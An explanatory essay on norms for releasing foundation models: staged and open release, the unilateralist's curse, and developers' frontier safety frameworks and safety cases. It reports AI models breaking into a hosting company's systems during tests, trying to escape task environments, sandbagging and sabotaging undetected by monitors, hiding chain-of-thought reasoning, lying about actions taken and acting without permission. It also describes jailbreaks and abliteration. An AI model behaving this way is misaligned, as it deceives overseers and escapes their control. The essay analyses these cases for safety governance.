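# Norms for the safe release of foundation models and for research misconduct: whether they exist and who might set them

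## What a release norm is and why it is in question

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people other than its developer can adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term at Stanford University and included the text generator GPT-3 among its examples. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are examples from 2026. Few organisations have the money and staff to build such a model. Each of them has to make a release decision, which covers who else may use the model, on what terms and when. Release norms are the shared rules, if there are any, that developers follow in making this decision. Researchers at Stanford wrote in 2021 and again in 2022 that the field had not settled on such rules.

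### What counts as release

A developer can keep a model for its own staff, give access to a few selected testers, offer it as a hosted service, or publish its weights, the numbers set in training that make the model work. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and users send it requests through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which takes requests from other software. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot take the model back. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines open foundation models as those with broadly available weights, such as Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion XL.

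*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the range of access into six levels, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Wider access lets outside researchers learn more about a system but gives the developer less control over how people use it.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with hand-picked samples | DeepMind's Gopher | Everything |
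| Gradual or staged | Larger versions or wider access over time | GPT-2 in 2019 | The timing of each step |
| Hosted | Simple inputs and outputs | Midjourney | Who has access, and for how long |
| Cloud or API | Queries from users' own software, sometimes further training | GPT-3 | Rate limits and monitoring of use |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components | Meta's OPT-175B | Little, since users can strip out content filters |
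| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | BLOOM | Almost nothing |

Staged release doesn't quite fit this list, because it is a schedule and the other levels are states. GPT-2, for example, was released in stages and ended up downloadable. A developer can also lose control of the schedule. In 2022 Stability AI released a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. Solaiman treats gating, the vetting of who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Gating works badly for downloads, since anyone who has the files can pass them on.

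There are probably more options than these. In a 2021 commentary published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), Sastry suggested layers of trust, in which approved auditors might see a model's internals while ordinary users saw only its output. Researchers might also send analysis jobs to a model without holding a copy of it, an arrangement that already exists for healthcare data.

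In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) divided the release decision into four questions: what to release, to whom, when and how. They counted publishing a paper as a form of release, because a detailed enough paper could let a well-funded reader rebuild the system. They wanted access to widen only when certain conditions were met, for example that the model had passed a safety standard and researchers had had some time to study it. They also thought that a developer's duties continue after release, much as they do for software, and that it should tell users when it changes or retires a model and take public reports of faults.

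Liang and colleagues used the word "release" more narrowly than most people who have joined the debate since. They meant research access, in which a developer lets external researchers study its data, code or models. They did not include testing a model on users or selling it in a product. Most later argument is about deployment, for which it is more useful to define "release" broadly, as any step that gives people outside the developer access to a model.

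The difference matters when citing the Stanford work because its two statements about missing norms cover different parts of the field. The 2022 statement that the community lacked norms on release was about access for researchers. The similar statement in the 2021 report was about deployed models, and Bommasani and colleagues explained that they set research models aside because those have wider latitude.

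### What the Stanford researchers found missing

Bommasani and colleagues began their 2021 discussion (section 5.6.3 of the report) by arguing that public policy tends to lag behind evidence of harm, and that society relies on professional norms in the meantime. For example, decades passed between the Tuskegee experiments, in which US government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated, and the ethics boards that now review research on human subjects.

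Bommasani and colleagues placed norms on a continuum from recommendation to requirement. A university or company can recommend a norm simply by following it publicly. To bring it closer to a requirement, institutions have to build it into their procedures, such as the rules for grant proposals, conference submissions or uploads to a model repository. Bommasani and colleagues judged that norms for responsible development and deployment were not yet well established, either as recommendations or as requirements. One of their examples was the model card, a short document that records a model's known capabilities, weaknesses and biases. Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, encouraged developers to post model cards but did not require it, and few developers filled them in.

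A year later Liang and colleagues found that the main developers had different release policies. EleutherAI, Meta and the BigScience project favoured broadly open release. OpenAI favoured staged release and gave the public access only through an API. Microsoft gave API access to a restricted set of academics. Google and DeepMind had published papers about their largest models but given no outsiders access to the models.

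That spread is good evidence that developers shared no rule about how open to be, but weaker evidence that they shared no conditional rule. Developers who all followed the maxim "widen access only as far as your tests support" could still choose different levels of access if their models and tests differed. Determining whether they shared such a rule requires knowing what they expected of one another.

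### Four tests for a norm

The philosopher Bicchieri addresses this difficulty in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) by explaining social norms through the expectations and preferences of the people who follow them. On her account, a social norm exists only if people know of a rule and the situations it applies to (contingency), believe that enough others follow it (empirical expectations), believe that others think people ought to follow it (normative expectations), and prefer to comply on condition that those expectations hold (conditional preferences).

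Common behaviour is therefore not enough to make a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) repeats Bicchieri's example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to. If every developer tests its models before release because customers complain about faulty ones, the testing is the same kind of habit, since each developer would continue even if its rivals stopped.

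When a rule forbids something, an observer sees only that the thing does not happen. Bicchieri points out that the observer cannot tell whether a norm is the reason without asking what people believe. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers, for example, may be following a norm of caution or a business plan.

People can also misjudge what others are willing to do. The encyclopedia entry describes a survey in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Each developer could likewise be willing to hold back a dangerous model but convinced that the others are not.

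A working definition follows from this. A norm is a rule that most members of a group follow, expect others to follow, and are prepared to enforce by criticism or sanction. For release, it yields four tests:

1. A stated rule: developers can point to words that say what must be true before a model goes out.
2. General conformity: most of the developers to whom the rule applies keep to it, including when that costs them something.
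3. A shared expectation of conformity: developers believe that the others keep to the rule and think that they ought to.
4. A sanction for breach: someone criticises, excludes or punishes a developer that breaks the rule.

The sanction test is stricter than Bicchieri's own account. She allows that a social norm may go entirely unenforced, and says that when people do enforce one, they do so informally, through anything from gossip to ostracism. Other writers give enforcement more weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as rules that typically come with regular patterns of behaviour, which social sanctions keep in place.

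It makes practical sense to ask for sanctions in this field because a developer that delays a model gives up revenue and attention. Liang and colleagues noted the strong economic incentives to move quickly. Bicchieri calls situations like this mixed-motive games, in which the parties' interests conflict but all of them could gain from cooperating. A norm can turn such a game into a coordination problem, but only while each player expects enough of the others to comply. A player who loses that expectation goes back to pursuing its own interests. Sanctions help keep the expectation credible. A release rule without sanctions might still be a norm, but there is reason to doubt that it would survive a case where complying was expensive.

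### The staged release of GPT-2

Release became a public controversy in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and declined to publish the full version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of the release. The company had built the model in four sizes. It published the smallest, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in February, followed by a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

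OpenAI said it was worried that people might use the models to write fake news, impersonate others in email, and automate abuse on social media. Larger models tended to write more reliably, so the company hoped to learn from the small ones before releasing larger ones. It also hoped the delay would give researchers time to prepare defences and the public time to become more sceptical of what it reads.

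During the interval, OpenAI signed agreements with research groups at four institutions. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and the Middlebury Institute studied what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin looked at whether statistical methods could detect its output. OpenAI's own staff watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans for it, but no direct misuse.

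Discussion of misuse had declined by the May release, and OpenAI thought that media attention to its own announcement had prompted the discussion in the first place. If so, publicity about the danger had attracted some of the people it was meant to guard against, though they showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state-backed groups do not plan in public forums, where the monitoring took place, so the finding of "minimal evidence of misuse" covers only amateurs and small operators.

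Bommasani and colleagues observed that the months of testing had exposed only some of the model's capabilities and limitations. They also objected to the developer choosing who gets early access, since this invites accusations of favouritism and of managing the product's image. A tester who fears losing access has a reason to keep quiet about unflattering results. They proposed that a neutral third party choose the testers instead.

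The programme's most awkward problem was that students outside it, at the Technical University of Munich and Brown University, independently replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, in Munich, had planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Brown group published theirs, partly to show that GPT-2 could be replicated.

Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the company could no longer rely on obscurity once it had described the model and released smaller versions, because motivated people could reproduce the result whether or not OpenAI published it. They still favoured partnerships with outside researchers, which they expected to matter more as systems grew more powerful. They left unresolved how a developer should warn those affected when it finds misuse.

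Judged by the four tests, GPT-2's release set an example that some developers followed. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their GROVER model in stages, and Hugging Face held back some internal models. Solaiman's later survey found that developers more often closed or limited access to language models after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters generally remained more open, while large companies kept most of their powerful models closed.

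The motives for that were mixed, so it may not be conformity to a norm. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property as well as misuse among the reasons for withholding components. There was also little shared expectation. In a poll Solaiman cites, about half of natural language processing researchers thought that professionals should bear ethical responsibility for later misuse of a system they had made public. She found no standards body for release and nobody who would convene the discussion by default.

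### Why separate decisions are a problem

In the GPT-2 case one replicator held back and another published, and the result for the public was the same as if both had published. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give a general account of this pattern in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine several agents who care only about the common good, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on their own estimate of the step's value, the group will take the step more often than it should, because the agent with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone.

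In the model, the step has a true value V*, which is negative, so nobody should take it. Each of N agents estimates V* with an independent random error d, whose cumulative distribution function is F. An agent goes ahead if its estimate is positive, which happens with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). The probability that at least one agent goes ahead is then P = 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and V* is −1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time, and with only four agents the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

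Suppose that ten developers could each release a dangerous model, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one wrongful release is about 40%. With twenty developers it is about 64%. The risk rises because more developers can make the mistake, even though each is as careful as before.

The calculation assumes that the developers err independently. Developers who read the same papers and run the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance of a wrongful release. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance would be 5%, as it is for one developer. If they all relied on one shared evaluation half the time and each judged alone the other half, the chance would be the average of 5% and 40%, about 23%. Dependence can also raise the chance. If some developers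 publish because others have held back, their errors fall on different occasions, and the chance can rise as high as 50%, the sum of ten separate risks of 5%.

Correlation between developers' judgements does not change the average number of wrongful releases. Ten developers with a 5% error rate will make an average of half a wrongful release per round of decisions, however alike they think. Shared judgement makes errors happen less often but several at a time. This is a real gain for open weights, since the first copy online may do most of the damage. The gain is smaller for hosted services, where the harm may grow with the number of services and a developer can still switch its own off. Developers have to judge better to bring the average down. Liang and colleagues gave this as their second reason for deciding together, since developers who share what they have learnt need not each rediscover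 the same harms. The curse is a more precise form of their first reason, that a single actor's unsafe release could do significant harm.

The fit with AI is imperfect. Bostrom and colleagues consider a single initiative that any agent could undertake, such as publishing one secret. Developers release different models, and the harm that one release adds depends on what others have already made available. People debating open weights call this added harm marginal risk. Developers also have commercial motives, which the model of the curse leaves out and which would presumably raise p. The curse is the problem that would remain if all developers were disinterested.

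Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents in such a position should become less willing to act alone. The agents can pool their evidence and reasoning. If they cannot communicate, each can demand a higher estimate of the action's value before acting, as a careful bidder at an auction lowers a bid to allow for the chance of winning only by overestimating. In one version of the model, where value and error both have a variance of 1, the best threshold rises from zero for a lone agent to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Or the agents can keep their own opinions but defer to the group when acting, through an institution or a majority vote. Norms are relevant to this last remedy, and a review board of the kind Liang and colleagues proposed would be one way to organise it.

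The main objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, is that much progress came from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, uses this concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. Their case for conformity is therefore strongest where nothing else holds people back. In AI, competition pushes developers to release products, but the wish to protect those products leads developers to keep the weights of the most powerful models in-house.

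Even a group that accepts the principle has to decide whose votes count. Bostrom and colleagues consider limiting the vote to agents who are able to take the step, which would make the voters easy to identify. But they recognize that millions of other people may bear the consequences, and that the rule excludes anyone who never acquired the means to take the step because they thought it a bad idea. For example, an AI laboratory that had judged a class of model too dangerous to build would have no say in whether others release such models.

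## How developers decide that a model is safe to release

The first of the four tests for a norm is whether there is a stated rule. That test is easier to pass now than in 2022, when Liang and colleagues compared release policies. Several large developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Anthropic introduced its framework in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early frameworks, all of which set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's safeguards fell short.

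OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to the company's own staff, and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The early reviews matter to outsiders too, because a model can do harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI has published enough about GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, for readers to follow it through each stage.

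### Measuring what the model can do

OpenAI starts with automated tests that it can run on every model. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or forbids release. A low score helps to rule that out. If a score is high, the company gathers slower evidence before deciding, such as outside evaluations and red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model do harm. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. The company makes the final determination through a "holistic judgment".

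OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach Critical, the company's top threshold for hacking ability. A model qualifies if it can write working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about) of all severity levels, in many hardened critical systems, without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

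On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was enough to trigger stricter rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards. In later tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system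 to give an ordinary user full control.

These results come from a handful of targets, but the threshold requires exploits in "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to extrapolate, and it did so cautiously when it rated Astra as Critical on 1 September. A less cautious developer could conclude from the same evidence that the model falls below the threshold.

Testers also have to decide how to score a refusal. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as successes when measuring what the model could do, assuming the model was able but unwilling. This risks overstating the model's abilities in order to avoid missing one. She finds the choice defensible, but objects that nothing in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, distinguishes a value judgement like this from a technical method.

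### Testing the safeguards and the model's conduct

Developers can still release a model above a threshold if its safeguards are good enough. With Astra, OpenAI had to guard against criminals using the model for attacks and against the model carrying out attacks that nobody had asked for.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, screens conversations with separate programs called classifiers, and applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model out of its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would get past the model's own refusals about half the time. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on the classifiers and account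 monitoring.

OpenAI tested how its models behave by giving them the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. It watched whether the models would try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests with its production safeguards off, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

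Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out on the way to an answer. The overview's most awkward finding for the release is that Astra has more control over this text than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI responds that these results come largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the evidence for Astra's good conduct also comes from tests, and a perfect score in the trap test is weaker evidence about a model that can hide its intentions than about a more transparent one.

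OpenAI released Astra with monitoring on all external uses in which the model operates tools. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI treated the model's alignment (its tendency to act as people intend) as the main safeguard and committed to accepting no further loss of monitorability. Better science could measure that loss more precisely, but someone would still have to decide how much loss is acceptable.

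### Who signs off and what outsiders see

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

Developers have to judge residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI's governance framework defines severe harm partly in numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, but gives no figure for the probability of such harm that the company will accept. Under the framework, residual risk has to stay within "acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins". *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe,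 who objects to companies making this judgement themselves because they have commercial interests in the answer.

Anthropic's arrangement relies more on periodic reports. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. For big advances in capability, the chief science officer, chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that elects directors) each have a chance to object.

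Outsiders see mostly what a developer chooses to publish. OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might change that judgment, but it commits to publishing only "details" of its assessments, in system cards and similar reports. Developers also largely decide whether outsiders can test a model before release. As Martino Lena notes, Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute early access to its model Mythos 5.1. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators.

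David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has left the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he argued in October 2026 that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and he blamed the culture of AI firms more than a lack of rules.

### Delay, restriction and cancellation

Astra's review led first to a delay. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to deploy. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Monitoring was one of the new precautions, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity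 it covers.

At release, ordinary users got a model that refuses advanced hacking work, while a small group of testers got fuller cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to extend those capabilities to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards may wrongly interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

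In April 2026, Anthropic instead restricted the whole of Claude Mythos Preview, another model with strong hacking skills, to selected organisations. Safety then depends less on refusals and classifiers, because the developer knows who the users are, but everyone else loses the model's harmless uses.

A government can also impose restrictions that no framework requires. *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes how the US administration revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable and apparently had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies. Nobody knew what standard a developer had to meet to get permission.

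OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, and did not cite a capability threshold. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal in September, in an interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Jain said the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was worse than GPT-6 Astra in both respects.

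The cancellation is weaker evidence of a norm than it appears. In November OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back to meet its safety standards. But in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the decision as a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A company might well shelve a deceptive product for that reason even if no other developer did the same.

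In November 2026, Business Standard relayed an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. Some of these models had reportedly concealed their reasoning or written misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. The account is second-hand and its sources are unnamed, but it fits the trend OpenAI measured in Astra. If the reports are accurate, more capability tests would not resolve the staff's fears, because the developers would have lost confidence in their tests of how models behave.

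### How the frameworks compare

The frameworks cover some of the same hazards, but their thresholds and procedures differ. The table compares the current policies of OpenAI and Anthropic with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* as of September 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned models; automated AI research | Cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned models |
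| Wording of thresholds | Tasks a model can do or help with, such as writing zero-day exploits without human help | Significant help with known weapons (CB-1) or novel ones (CB-2) | Enough help to an attacker to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Action required | At High, safeguards before deployment; at Critical, also during development | Risk Reports on the danger and the safeguards, and a published roadmap of further safeguards | A safety case before general release |
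| Who can accept the remaining risk | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Senior executives, with the board and the trust | A corporate governance body |

The other two companies took different approaches in 2025. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. It reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Meta committed to stop developing any such model. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* set numerical limits on models' behaviour. For example, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information.

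OpenAI uses High and Critical as severity levels for several hazards, while Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 cover only chemical and biological weapons. Astra's Critical rating for hacking therefore has no equivalent on the CB scale.

The two scales differ even within biology. OpenAI's High applies to a model that gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's nearest counterpart is CB-1. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can operate laboratory equipment and produce a "regulated or novel" biological threat from start to finish without human help. A model that could make a known, regulated pathogen by itself would therefore be Critical on OpenAI's scale without crossing CB-2, which requires the threat to be novel. Anthropic's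 levels also change over time. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons and another for automated AI research.

### Restraint that depends on competitors

Anthropic's policy once required the company to temporarily stop training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to the original version quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each capability level with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable.

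Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the commitment with an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Under the appendix, Anthropic would delay a dangerous model only if the company had a significant lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not halt work on such a model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The latest version found, 3.4 from July 2026, keeps the appendix.

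Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful developers would lose their influence and their ability to study the most advanced models. The company had hoped that other firms would adopt similar policies and that these would become industry standards or inform laws, but it says only part of this happened. Anthropic (2026) also presented the new version of its policy as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

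In an earlier post on the new policy, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on. He thought the company had replaced firm barriers to release with arguments that it finds reasonable itself, though he gave it credit for saying so openly rather than breaking the promise silently. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected to the suggestion that the pledge had always depended on others, arguing that the policy could have said so if that had been the intention.

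The critics are right that the meaning of the pledge changed. Whether the change makes dangerous releases more likely depends on how many developers adopt the same clause. Suppose again that ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, but that all ten have comparable models ready and one release frees the other nine to follow. The 40% chance that at least one developer errs then becomes a 40% chance that all ten release, and the average number of wrongful releases per round rises from 0.5 to 4. The best argument for the clause is that the later releases may do less harm than the first, because the capability is already available. This argument is stronger for open weights than for hosted models, because the first developer could withdraw a hosted model and make the capability unavailable again if others had not followed.

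Other developers have versions of the same idea. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But it must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The word "uniquely" in Meta's framework had a similar effect, since a model cannot uniquely enable something that a competitor's model already makes possible.

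OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is some evidence that a developer will hold back on its own. *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* reproduces an August post in which Altman wrote that the field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company later complained that such choices had hurt it competitively, and that it had made them without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, but said the decision had nothing to do with safety incidents.

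Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed shared limits on capability. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to exceed a limit. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. The third test for a norm requires developers to share an expectation that others will follow the rule, but without verification or enforcement, each developer has to guess whether the others are doing so.

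### Safety cases before training continues

The proposal for shared limits would require developers to show that a model is safe before they proceed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Requiring a safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which can no longer proceed just because its tests have found no danger, as it could if it relied on thresholds alone.

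Anthropic's August Risk Report takes this form in its treatment of misaligned models. One of its main claims is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four arguments support the claim, and each by itself makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can make a stronger case if they are independent, but two of them, Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones, depend on its ability to recognise misalignment. If its methods miss some kinds of misalignment, both arguments are weaker than they look. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could cause its methods to miss misalignment.

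On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

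The document would cover how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions measures such as penalising models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and hiding the chain of thought from automated graders so that training doesn't teach a model to disguise it.

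The approval procedure, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, has several steps:

1. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case.
2. A colleague outside that work writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
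4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem may invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause the affected runs.

OpenAI also wants to use performance reviews to hold leaders accountable for the runs they oversee. Auditors would get enough access to check the argument, and the company would publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

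The veto is a real change from a system in which one group advises and the leadership decides. A run goes ahead only if every reviewer approves, which reverses the unilateralist's curse by letting the most pessimistic reviewer decide rather than the most optimistic. If three reviewers each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous run, all three would do so less than 1% of the time. The reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent, however, since they read the same document and work for the same company. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff to the reviewers, so that the power to stop a run is not limited to one level of management.

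The guidelines still leave the hardest decisions to the reviewers' judgement, namely how much risk is acceptable and whether the list of dangers is complete. Mowshowitz worries about relying on such a list, since it covers only what its writers thought of. He also wants OpenAI to treat an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. Otherwise a developer could conclude that a model behaves well when it has only been contained.

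By November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its requirements were slowing releases. The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a model that meets them still needs a separate decision before staff or customers can use it.

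## The dispute over releasing model weights

The classifiers and account limits that guard GPT-6 Astra work only while the model stays on servers that OpenAI or its partners control. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up such controls, so it needs another way to decide whether release is safe. Researchers and companies disagree about how to decide this, and about whether anyone should publish the weights of the most capable models.

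### What publishing the weights changes

Kapoor and colleagues identify five ways open models differ from closed ones. More people can obtain open models, users can modify them more freely and run them on their own hardware, and the developer can neither withdraw them nor monitor their use. A developer can ask hosting sites to stop offering a model, but existing copies keep working. This also makes flaws difficult to fix. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that a developer can't make users install a corrected version, and that criminals have a reason not to install it.

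Users can also remove the safeguards. A developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again through fine-tuning, a short course of further training. Another technique, abliteration, stops a model from refusing requests at all. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face brought up more than 8,000 models. Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards of closed models, which some developers let customers fine-tune, but those developers can watch for abuse and close accounts.

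Releasing a model's weights lets outside researchers do things that hosted services don't normally allow. They can study the model's internal workings, repeat an experiment after the developer has retired the hosted version, and examine behaviour that a company's filters would block. But they also need the training data to trace a bias to its source or to check whether the model had already seen the questions in a test, and most developers of open models don't publish that data.

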